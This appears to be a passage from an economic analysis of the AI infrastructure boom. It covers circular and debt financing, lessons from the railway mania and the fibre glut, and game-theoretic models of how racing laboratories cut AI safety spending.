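Supplier finance is soundest when the customer's own customers pay cash, the supplier could resell the equipment, and outsiders can see which sales the supplier financed. Carmakers lend to buyers on this basis. Supplier finance inflates demand when the customer wouldn't otherwise have bought and other companies use the sale to judge how much to build. Suppose cash sales grow from 100 to 110 and the supplier finances another 20, so total sales rise by 30%. A company that expects another 30% next year will plan for total sales of 169, but cash sales growing at 10% will reach only 121.

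The direct investments are small compared with the whole build-out. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said hyperscalers and chip makers have invested over $100 billion of equity in laboratories and cloud start-ups, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. That is about a seventh of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. But Barr called the money critical for the smaller firms that receive it, and a modest investment can support a much larger purchase commitment. The BIS found that circular deals and leases from outside developers together account for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue.

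Outside lenders may soon provide more of the money. Six finance firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, plan to raise $500 billion to lend to Nvidia's customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) describes this as an admission that customers can't or won't finance their purchases in the usual way. The arrangement could equally be healthier if the lenders assess the customers themselves and bear the losses. It would be less reassuring if Nvidia guaranteed the loans. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future investments and guarantees.

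### Who would bear the losses?

The amounts in the table overlap, so they can't be added together. The first four rows come from the Fed's November report and Barr's speech about it, as described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The last row is the BIS economists' January estimate.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt of seven large technology firms, expected by the end of 2026 | Over $800 billion |
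| Leases those firms have signed that have not started | Over $1 trillion |
| Their guarantees and contracts to pay for supplies whether or not they use them | Over $2 trillion |
| Large US banks' exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, private credit funds, utilities and related vehicles | Close to $1 trillion |
| Private credit owed by AI firms | Over $200 billion |

Companies sold more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Estimates for the hyperscalers alone vary. The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that the five largest sold $370.7 billion of bonds by early November, while the rating agency Fitch, quoted in *KI-Anleihen*, counts about $277 billion in the United States.

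If a large laboratory stopped paying its bills, its shareholders would lose first. Amazon or Google would then have to find new tenants for the machines, probably at lower rents, and could cover the loss from other profits. A smaller cloud company or a developer that had borrowed to build might miss loan payments. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskiest parts of that debt. Ordinary savers own some of the safer debt through index funds, which have to buy more of a company's bonds as it borrows more. Hyperscalers made up about 3% of the main indices of highly rated US corporate bonds in September, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026).

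Losses grow if borrowers have to sell their chips in a hurry. Suppose a cloud company has chips worth $100 and owes $70, and its lender caps the loan at 70% of the chips' value. A fall in demand cuts their value to $80. To meet the cap, the company has to sell about $47 worth of chips, more than half of what it owns, and repay debt with the proceeds. If other owners are selling too and the price falls another 15% before the company sells, its chips are worth $68, less than its debt. A company that had borrowed only $40 wouldn't have had to sell anything.

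Firms that need cash quickly may have to sell assets at low prices, which economists call a fire sale. *The AI investment race* finds that fire-sale losses grow with debt because AI hardware is so specialised. It also finds that one firm's failure can spread through circular investments, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network. Part of a fire-sale loss is a gain for whoever buys the chips cheaply, so that part is more a private loss than a waste of capital, but chips that nobody can afford to run would be wasted.

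Contagion can also spread through projects that look unrelated. Two lenders may finance data centres in different states and both depend on rent from the same laboratory. Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su mapped such links and modelled what would happen if AI proved less productive than expected. When they removed the spread of missed payments between the main firms, private losses fell by about 30%, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. Most of the losses in their model would therefore occur even without contagion.

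The links are hard to see from outside. The BIS says that companies typically disclose little about the terms of these deals, and that borrowers could pledge the same asset to several lenders. It also warns that construction contractors, whose finances are often weak, would suffer quickly if hyperscalers stopped building.

Borrowing can weaken a boom even before anyone defaults. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes a loop in which customers' purchase commitments raise a company's value, which lets it borrow to build more. If investors doubt the commitments, the company's value falls and it can borrow less, which makes its existing debt harder to refinance. According to iAfrica, Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029.

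### How much danger is there?

The largest borrowers can afford large losses. In August, John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that companies with high earnings were managing the extra debt, and that he was "not as worried" about the risk it posed to financial stability (The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026)). In November, after the autumn fall in share prices, Barr said he was more worried about investors who had borrowed to buy shares than about direct losses, because the boom still relied on a limited amount of debt.

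The $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and contracts is also less alarming than it sounds, because it is the most the firms could have to pay, with no discount for payments due many years from now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it was the firms' own leases and orders. Only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion, was guarantees for other companies, and most of that would be Nvidia's Ohio commitment. The small share of guarantees makes a chain of failures less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk of overinvestment, because Microsoft has to pay for a data centre it has leased for itself even if customers never arrive.

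The Fed thinks that under these arrangements, large firms might absorb losses that would otherwise reach the rest of the financial system, or might be much more exposed than their balance sheets suggest (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). Both could happen at once, since the large firms can protect lenders only by taking the losses themselves.

The stress test that Chicago Booth describes found possible losses of up to $140 billion, about a fifth of the four largest companies' capex for 2026. The first losses would fall mostly outside regulated banks. Losses that large would hurt the funds and insurers involved, but the study's author doesn't expect a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* also concludes that the financial system could probably absorb an AI bust.

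Major share indices fell by 4–6% over three months in the autumn, and the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank still thought that complex and circular financing was making stress more likely to spread. A modest fall in share prices doesn't show what would happen if a major tenant stopped paying rent.

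Strong demand also protects lenders for now. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose 110% year on year in its latest quarter, and investors have ordered more of the hyperscalers' bonds than were on sale. But some of Nvidia's growth comes from the same spending that the bonds finance, so that growth isn't independent evidence that the borrowers can repay.

How reassuring this is depends on how much more the companies borrow. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su found that existing projects have substantial equity to absorb losses, but in their model debt pays for nearly 60% of the coming expansion. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to fund 35% of their 2027 capital spending by selling bonds. If that spending passes $1 trillion, as Fitch says analysts expect, they would sell more than $350 billion of bonds that year.

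## What remains after an investment bust, and what is wasted?

If AI companies can't repay their debts, their data centres will still exist. Someone may buy the machines cheaply and put them to good use. Investors would then lose a great deal, but society would lose much less. How much society loses depends on how long the assets last and what people would otherwise have done with the money, electricity and labour. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s both left useful networks behind, but the builders could probably have provided most of the benefit for less.

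### Britain's railways in the 1840s

In 1845 Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, and enthusiasts hoped for more than 20,000 within about six years. Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) puts companies' investment during this boom, known as the Railway Mania, at £163 million from 1844 to 1850. Spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, about three times the share that the hyperscalers' forecasts imply for 2026. Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

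Share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë's shares, once worth £120 each, were down to £20. Dividends dropped from 7.0% of the capital invested in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, as Campbell and Turner (2015) report in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*

Odlyzko traces the losses to several errors that compounded. Official projections typically had a railway line earning 7% a year on its cost. A line expected to cost £100 therefore needed £11.67 in annual revenue, since running costs were expected to take 40% of it. In practice, lines cost about 50% more than planned, brought in 30–40% less revenue and spent half of it on running costs. With revenue 35% below plan, the £100 line would bring in £7.58 a year, keep £3.79 after running costs and return 2.5% on its actual cost of £150.

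Competition between railway companies also held down their revenue. Campbell and Turner digitised the railway guides of 1843 and 1850 and calculated, for each stretch of track, whether passengers could still complete their journeys by rail without it. Passengers had no alternative rail route for 67% of stretches in 1843, but for only 29% in 1850. Passenger numbers rose by 180% during the decade, while receipts from passengers rose by only 109%, partly because companies had to compete on fares.

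Campbell and Turner liken the railway expansion to a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies that existed in 1843 had not expanded, rivals would have built the new lines and competed for more of their traffic. The companies most exposed to rivals built the most track, and those with larger networks earned higher returns on capital. The finding about returns is weaker evidence, because it rests on 17 companies and the largest may have owned the best routes from the start. A line could lose money and still be worth building if it protected its owner's existing lines. The York and North Midland earned 10.1% on its old network and lost 0.3% on the lines it added during the boom, but the new lines may have kept a rival away from the old ones.

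Whether Britain overinvested depends on what people could have known. Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the losses by mid-1846. Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845, and their plans implied £60 million by about 1850, more than a tenth of the British economy. Revenue reached only £15 million in 1852. Campbell is less critical of investors in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), finding that they forecast dividends well in the short term but couldn't see further ahead. A recent success also misled them. Odlyzko describes the railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable in *This time is different* (2010).

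### Should Britain have built more slowly?

The railways were useful even though they earned investors little. From 1845 to 1852, investors put in another £180 million, and yearly revenue rose by £8.9 million. After running costs, that left about £4.5 million a year, a return of 2.5%. Assuming the money could have earned 4% elsewhere, it would have brought in £7.2 million a year.

Postponing the whole expansion by a year would therefore have saved investors about £2.7 million. But customers would have lost a year of the new railways' value to them above the price they paid. If that extra value was more than about 30% of the price, society would have lost more from the delay than investors saved. It may well have been that high, since carrying coal a dozen miles by road doubled its cost, according to Odlyzko.

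Choosing better routes would probably have saved more than waiting. The economist Mark Casson designed a 13,000-mile network that could have done the work of the 20,000 miles Britain had in 1914, for about 25% less. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts this design and notes that in the 1850s Robert Stephenson, a leading railway engineer, gave estimates of the waste ranging from 14% to 25%.

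Odlyzko doubts, however, that government planners would have done better. Most people in the 1840s, including Prime Minister Robert Peel, wanted direct lines between large cities. They overestimated how far passengers would travel. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds line expected an average trip of 31 miles, but the average was 14. By the early 1850s, direct lines were widely recognised as expensive mistakes. A pause of a few years might have prevented some of them, if enough lines had already been running for people to learn from.

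### Was 97% of the fibre really idle?

In the late 1990s, American companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks. European mobile phone companies spent a similar amount on licences to use radio frequencies. Odlyzko counts both as investment disasters, but they used up very different amounts of resources. The licence money went to governments, which could spend it on something else, while the fibre money paid for cable and the labour to bury it. Investors lost much more in total. *Dark fiber* (2017) cites an estimate of $750 billion by the journalist Om Malik, which presumably includes falls in share prices.

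Many builders believed a claim, spread by the telecoms company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was actually doubling about once a year, according to *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, The Wall Street Journal, 2002). Over four years, the first rate would multiply traffic about 25,000-fold and the second only 16-fold. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) adds that changes in technology and regulation had made forecasts highly uncertain.

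Even a company that forecast demand correctly could fail. Odlyzko (2023) recalls in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that Global Crossing planned its first Atlantic cable on the assumption that traffic would double every year. But it wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get cable, ships and permits, so, like the shipowners described earlier, it underestimated how much they would build.

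People often say that only about 3% of the fibre was in use after the crash. One source is Dreazen's article, which quotes an estimate of 2.7% from the research firm TeleGeography, and another is a March 2001 report by the bank Merrill Lynch. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) explains that Merrill's 3% was the average traffic on capacity that was already switched on. Merrill's report also estimated that 35% of fibres were lit, meaning connected to equipment that could send signals through them.

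Other estimates vary widely. Channel Futures (2001) reports the consultancy TeleChoice's study of 22 intercity routes, and Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) gives later figures from TeleGeography.

| What the estimate measures | Share |
|---|---|
| Average traffic on active capacity, 2001 (Merrill Lynch) | 3% |
| Average traffic on capacity including backup lines, 2002 (Merrill Lynch) | 10.7% |
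| Fibres lit, 2001 (Merrill Lynch) | 35% |
| Fibres lit on 22 intercity routes, 2001 (TeleChoice) | 22% |
| Fibres carrying traffic, 2003 (TeleGeography) | 10% |
| Channels lit on the fibres carrying traffic, 2003 (TeleGeography) | 10% |

The last two rows together imply that networks were using about 1% of what the fibre could have carried with every channel lit. TeleGeography's earlier figure of 2.7% was therefore probably also a share of potential capacity, not of fibres.

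Even a healthy network looks mostly idle by the first two measures. Average use had historically been about 15%, because networks have to handle peaks in traffic and keep spare lines for breakdowns. OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer with an interest in selling more cable, even predicted a shortage as early as the following winter. The shortage does not seem to have come, since, according to Communications of the ACM, companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the next decade.

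Unused fibre is also a poor measure of wasted money. Laser Focus World points out that digging and rights of way cost far more than the fibre itself, so it makes sense to lay hundreds of spare strands at once. A company can add the expensive electronics one channel at a time as customers arrive. Unused strands are therefore closer to a cheap option on future capacity than to idle chips in a data centre.

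*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that companies owned from those they swapped or leased, and concludes that companies did not physically build too much. Odlyzko's figures suggest how this could be true despite the glut of capacity. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold and demand grew about fourfold, but potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Most of that increase came from better equipment, which let each fibre carry roughly 100 times as much.

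Slower building would therefore probably have given customers most of the benefit at less cost, because companies that waited for better equipment would have needed much less fibre. Customers would have missed some of the price war, in which bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, but better equipment would have lowered prices anyway.

Accounts differ on what happened to the spare fibre. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says that networks eventually used all of it. In 2023 Odlyzko, who had no firm data, had the impression that companies never lit much of it because better fibre came on the market. He thought they did thread some of the new fibre through empty conduits left from the boom. If he is right, the trenches and conduits kept their value much better than the fibre laid during the boom.

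Bankruptcy can keep an asset in use after its first owners have lost nearly everything. Iridium, a satellite phone company, had invested about $6 billion when it failed in 1999, and private investors later bought it for $25 million, according to Caslon. The new owners needed enough revenue to cover the running costs and a return on $25 million, rather than on $6 billion.

### Do bubbles pay for useful experiments?

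Some economists think booms like these are worth their cost. According to Wang and Chen, Carlota Perez argues that technological revolutions often begin with an installation phase, in which excited investors pay for new infrastructure before the rest of the economy has learned to use it. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, argues that bubbles fund trial and error that a sober calculation of returns would not justify. He worries more about bubbles financed by bank credit.

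Jeff Bezos made a similar argument about AI in October 2025, when he called the boom an "industrial bubble" and said society would benefit from the inventions even if many investors lost money. Bezos founded Amazon and has invested in Project Prometheus, so he has a stake in the argument.

The best evidence for this view comes from startups. In 2013 Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that startups first funded when venture money was plentiful were more likely than others to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money was partly responsible, because it let investors back riskier and more original ideas.

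Riskier bets do not necessarily have a better average result. Suppose 10% of startups succeed in normal times and each success is worth 20 times its cost, so the average startup is worth twice its cost. If a boom lowers the success rate to 8%, each success has to be worth 25 times its cost to keep the average the same. The boom could still be good for society if other companies learn enough from the startups' patents, or even from their failures.

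Survivors also dominate the stories people tell about productive bubbles. Amazon survived the dot-com crash and became enormous, while most people have forgotten the companies that closed and taught little. A fair test would count those failures and compare what happened with what would have happened without the bubble. Amazon might have grown more slowly with less investment available, or it might have faced fewer badly run competitors.

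A technology can also succeed too late to justify the original investment. In 1845 William Aytoun mocked the Railway Mania with a story about an absurd railway in the Scottish Highlands. Odlyzko notes that readers linked it to a real proposal for the valley of Strathfillan, and that two railways ran through the valley by 1894. An investor who had built one in 1846 would have been right about the route, but at a 4% interest rate, £1 received in 1894 was worth only about £0.15 in 1846.

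The argument for experiments supports some AI spending much better than the rest. AMI Labs is testing an idea that the largest laboratories have not built their businesses on, and other researchers could learn from the result. A company that builds a tenth data center campus with the same chips as its first nine mostly learns whether customers will pay for more capacity, and it could learn much of that from the campuses it already has.

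### What would survive an AI bust?

After three idle years, an asset that loses 25% of its value each year retains 42% of its original value (0.75³), while one that loses 4% a year retains 88%. The table applies these rates to the $8.2 billion campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes, using the higher rate for computing equipment and the lower one for everything else. It also shows a seven-year slump, roughly how long demand for fibre would have taken to catch up with capacity after 2001 if demand had kept doubling every year.

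| Part of the campus | Cost, $ billion | Value after three idle years | Value after seven idle years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Building | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Power equipment and connection | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Whole campus | 8.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Computing equipment accounts for more than 90% of the loss over three years. If it lost only 15% of its value a year, as resale prices suggest, the campus would keep 70% of its value instead of 57%. At either rate, the comparison with railways and fibre makes an AI bust look less wasteful than it would be, because most of the money in a data centre is spent on computing equipment, which ages faster than the rest.

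Owners would probably cut prices before leaving chips switched off, so customers would gain part of what investors lost. The building and power connection would be worth keeping if another tenant wanted them, but a remote site with cooling designed for AI chips may suit few other businesses. A grid connection near a city could serve a factory or an ordinary cloud data centre. Such a connection is AI's closest equivalent to the empty conduits of the 1990s, but power makes up only about 5% of this campus's cost.

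A trained model doesn't wear out, and a bankrupt laboratory could sell it or publish it for anyone to use. But after three years, a newer open-weight model might do everything the old one could at a lower running cost. The old model's resale value would then be close to zero, even though it had been useful while people were paying for it.

Research knowledge can outlast the chips and the company if someone else learns it. A cheaper way to train models remains useful if the laboratory publishes it or its researchers take it to another job. Records of failed experiments are easier to lose, although they could save another laboratory from repeating them.

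Trained staff can also move, but a slump may push them out of the field. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) reports that employment in American telecommunications grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001, then turned down. Some of the people who left presumably never used their training again.

### Training similar models several times

The AI race could waste some capital even without a bust. On the figures given earlier, Anthropic spends about $26 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use. If half of that work repeated what another laboratory had already done, the duplication would cost $13 billion a year. Five laboratories of the same size, each duplicating the same share, would waste $65 billion a year, about 9% of what the four largest companies plan to spend on capex in 2026.

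Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of their training duplicates rivals' work. Some duplication is useful, because a laboratory that reproduces a rival's method may improve it, and customers pay less when several companies sell similar models, just as parallel railways forced fares down. But unlike a railway, a finished model costs almost nothing to copy. Much duplicated training happens only because laboratories keep their models and methods secret, though they might invest less in new ones if they had to share them.

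### What else could people have done with the resources?

The opportunity cost to society of building a data centre is the value of what people would otherwise have done with the same resources. It can be much lower than the price if workers and equipment would have been idle, or higher if a bottleneck keeps others from getting the resources they need.

Electricity is one such bottleneck. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, according to Wang and Chen. Where power companies can build enough new supply, the cost is mainly fuel and equipment. Where they can't, a data centre may prevent a factory from opening. An empty data centre uses little electricity, but it can still keep the factory from opening if it holds a grid connection the factory is waiting for.

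Salaries can be a misleading measure of wasted talent. If rival laboratories bid a researcher's pay up from $1 million to $10 million, the extra $9 million is a transfer to the researcher. Society gives up whatever that person would have done elsewhere, which could be a better medical device or much the same work at another AI company.

It is also hard to tell how much funding AI has diverted from other startups. In the first nine months of 2026, startups outside AI raised about $89 billion of American venture money, a small share of a record total. They have lost funding to AI only if they would have raised more than that without the boom.

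The Railway Mania shows that one industry's share of investment can grow without investment elsewhere falling. Railways' share of British investment rose from 17% in 1844 to 50% in 1847, but by Odlyzko's figures, investment outside the railways also rose, from £25 million to £44 million. The Times nevertheless described a battle "of life or death between railways and trade". A financial panic struck in the autumn of 1847, and investment fell in 1848 both in the railways and elsewhere.

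### The cost of a recession

A recession could cost more than the wasted machines. American spending on telecoms equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001. That fall cut economic growth by more than a third of a percentage point, according to an economist quoted in The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002).

AI investment is larger relative to the economy. The BIS cites some estimates that it contributed roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025. A 24% cut in the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex forecast would equal about 0.6% of US GDP, although foreign suppliers would bear part of it.

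Suppose a quarter of the $1.97 trillion of AI capital that the hyperscalers may own at the end of 2027 stood idle for three years. If the idle capital lost value at the same rate as the campus above, the loss would be about $210 billion. A recession that reduced US output by 1% for two years would cost about $630 billion. The size of any recession would depend on how quickly other industries hired laid-off workers and how central banks and governments responded.

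It would also depend on how suddenly the companies stopped building. British railway investment took three years to fall from £44 million to £13 million, because finishing a half-built line for a small return was better than abandoning it for nothing. The AI companies' long contracts could also spread out a fall in spending, but only by making them pay for data centres they would no longer choose to start.

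## Does the race reduce spending on safety?

Some AI researchers worry that an AI system could kill a great many people by escaping human control or helping someone make a weapon. Laboratories spend money, compute and staff time on making such a catastrophe less likely. Racing gives them a reason to spend less on this, because chips used to test whether one model is dangerous could be training the next one. A laboratory that moves chips from testing to training keeps the benefit of finishing sooner, while everyone shares the harm if the model is dangerous.

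Economic models suggest that racing lowers both the share of resources that goes to safety and the time available for safety work. Total spending on safety could still rise, because the race attracts so much money. Laboratories publish too little about their spending to show how large either effect is.

### Cutting corners to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this temptation in 2016. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), explains the model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

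Suppose team A's capability is 0.3 higher than team B's. Each team values its own safe success at 100, the other's safe success at 50, and a disaster at nothing. If A chooses a safety level of s and wins, B can expect 50s. But B could win instead by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.3, which would bring it almost 100(s − 0.3). B therefore prefers to cut corners if

100(s − 0.3) > 50s,

which means s > 0.6. A can keep its lead only by choosing a safety level of 0.6 or less, so the chance of disaster is at least 40%. If the two teams are equally capable, each can gain by undercutting any safety level above zero, and disaster becomes certain.

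The model gives such extreme results because even the smallest lead wins everything, as in the all-pay auction described earlier. Emery and colleagues let the weaker performer win some of the time, and found that teams then took fewer risks with safety. In the 2016 model, teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, but Emery and colleagues found that this knowledge often makes the race safer if a small lead improves the odds of winning only moderately, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

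In the 2016 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Another of their changes lets the loser's AI cause one too, which raises the risk because teams that are behind cut more corners and each team relies partly on the others to be careful.

### Racing toward an expected loss

More money does not always make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as generally capable as a person. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average.

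Suppose six firms race for a prize of 100. There is a 29% chance of a catastrophe, which would cost every firm its existing business, also worth 100. If there is no catastrophe, each firm has a one-in-six chance of winning. A firm that races therefore expects to gain about 12 from the prize and lose 29 from catastrophe, for a total of −17. If it leaves, it gives up its chance at the prize but still faces nearly the same risk from the other five, so it expects about −29. It therefore stays in the race, although all six would be better off if nobody raced.

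More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer below the critical number of firms and more dangerous above it. A simplified example shows one way this can happen. Let a be the share of its resources that a firm spends on speed, and suppose that a is also the chance of catastrophe if that firm reaches AGI first. The prize and the existing business are again worth 100 each. Winning is then worth 100(1 − a) − 100a to the firm on average, and its chance of winning at any moment is proportional to a. Multiplying the two gives 100(a − 2a²), so a little more speed adds in proportion to

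100(1 − 4a).

But reaching AGI also ends the race, so the firm gives up U, the value it expected from the race continuing. The firm adds speed until 100(1 − 4a) = U. If U is zero, it spends 25% on speed. If U is positive, the firm has something to lose by finishing carelessly, so it spends less than 25%. If U is negative, it expects to be hurt by a rival's AGI, so it spends more than 25% to get there first.

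Extra resources bring AGI closer, which makes U matter more in either direction. The table assumes firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with modest resources, and one year with ten times as much.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe, modest resources | Chance of catastrophe, ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
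| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

The critical number in this example is three, but it would be different if the prize were larger or a catastrophe harmed firms less. Nobody has measured it for the real industry. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda suggesting that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Investors are currently adding competitors instead, by funding new laboratories with billion-dollar first rounds.

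### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Racing can also leave people less time to learn how to make AI safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates this effect for what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's main example, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule limiting their research.

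Each laboratory in the model spends 5% of its compute on safety and chooses how to divide the rest between customers and research on more capable models. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. The cost is that laboratories wait longer for their profits and spend longer with each risky model. If x is the share of compute that goes to research, his baseline numbers give a takeoff period, in months, of

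T = 12 · log₂(1 + 1.83 · √(0.5/x)).

When the laboratories spend 50% of their compute on research, T is 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% adds only about four months, because their total compute doubles every six months, which makes up for much of the cut. To extend T to 69 months, they must cut research to 0.06% of compute, which is close to stopping it.

Laboratories have two commercial reasons to choose the faster schedule. The first is a better chance of winning the market prize. If three laboratories are level, arriving a month earlier raises one laboratory's chance from 33.3% to about 35%. The prize is worth three times the business that each laboratory would keep anyway, so this increases what the laboratory can expect to own by about 2.5%. The second reason is that profits start a month sooner, which adds another 0.25%.

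The other force is that a catastrophe at any laboratory would wipe out all three, but each laboratory counts only the harm to itself. A laboratory that delays alone for a month removes only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three would remove. Its delay is therefore worth 2.75% to it only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by about 8.3 percentage points (measured as hazard added up over the period, which is close to a probability when it is small). Under a common rule, all three delay together and none loses ground, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by just 0.25 points.

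The table removes one force at a time.

| What each laboratory responds to | Compute for research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and a third of the danger it creates | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The contest, and all of the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the danger it creates | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

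Ending the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if laboratories first had to count all the danger they create, ending the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other's effects. Gan averages the two figures and attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

These percentages depend heavily on his assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%. If racing carries a 25% risk, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months under the common rule. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their compute on research, then works out how strong the contest must be for them to choose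 that share. If the racing risk is below about 12%, or takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no contest is strong enough to make them choose it.

The 69 months also may not be the best schedule for society, because the common rule maximises the laboratories' expected value. It leaves out both what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner and what the public would lose in a catastrophe. Safety knowledge in the model grows with time and with the share of compute spent on safety, but not with total compute, so the model omits one of the main arguments for large AI budgets, that they can pay for more safety research.

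Even so, the model shows why a safety budget alone is a poor measure of caution. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk under racing from 75% to 54%. But the laboratories also raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra compute from customers, because safer development makes speed less dangerous to them. With the same safety share and a common rule, the risk is 4%.

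The models predict different responses from rivals when one firm slows down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if a firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize. In his main example, if one laboratory cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

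### When firms hold back

Competition can also delay releases, because each firm may prefer to let a rival go first. Suppose two laboratories have similar systems, so either both are safe or neither is. There is a 20% chance that they are unsafe, and releasing an unsafe system would cost its owner 700. A safe system would earn 100 a year for two years if nobody else sold one.

A laboratory that releases first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 700 = −60 in the first year. If the system is safe, its rival joins in the second year and takes 40% of the market, so the first laboratory can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48 that year. Its expected loss over the two years is 12. The rival, which waits to see whether the system is safe, can expect 0.8 × 40 = 32. Together they can expect to gain 20 from a release, but neither wants to go first.

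Choi and colleagues find that when the danger is modest, firms tend to release too early because of the advantage of being first. When the danger is greater, they may wait for each other. When it is greater still, no firm releases, which is also what firms acting together would choose. Waiting is less of a problem when firms can learn almost as much from private tests as from a public release.

Firms may also hold back because a catastrophe would end their own profits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep developing a technology as it becomes more dangerous, until they decide to stop for good. Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%. If both advance, each gains only about 5%, so together they would choose to stop once the risk of disaster reached 5% a year. Competing firms in this example continue until the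 risk reaches 20%, because each compares stopping with advancing alone. They eventually stop if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If each finds out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes.

In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to pause while safety research catches up, then start again. Suppose that safety research advances at 40% of the speed at which firms could develop AI. If racing together raises their profits by 5% a year, keeping pace with safety research raises them by 2%. Both firms do better by keeping pace if racing carries a risk of catastrophe of more than 3% a year.

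A firm that is keeping pace may still be tempted to pull ahead and take its rival's customers. When the risk is low, both firms give in to this temptation and race. When the risk is intermediate, they may settle into either racing or keeping pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing cannot last, even though the firms care only about their own profits. Keeping pace is harder to maintain if a firm can hide its newest models, because it can then build a large lead before its rival responds.

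Firms in both papers know how large the danger is, but real laboratories don't, and people who think the danger is small are probably more likely to start a laboratory. The models therefore give some reason to expect restraint from laboratories that believe in the danger, but very little reason to expect it from those that don't.

### What laboratories spend on safety

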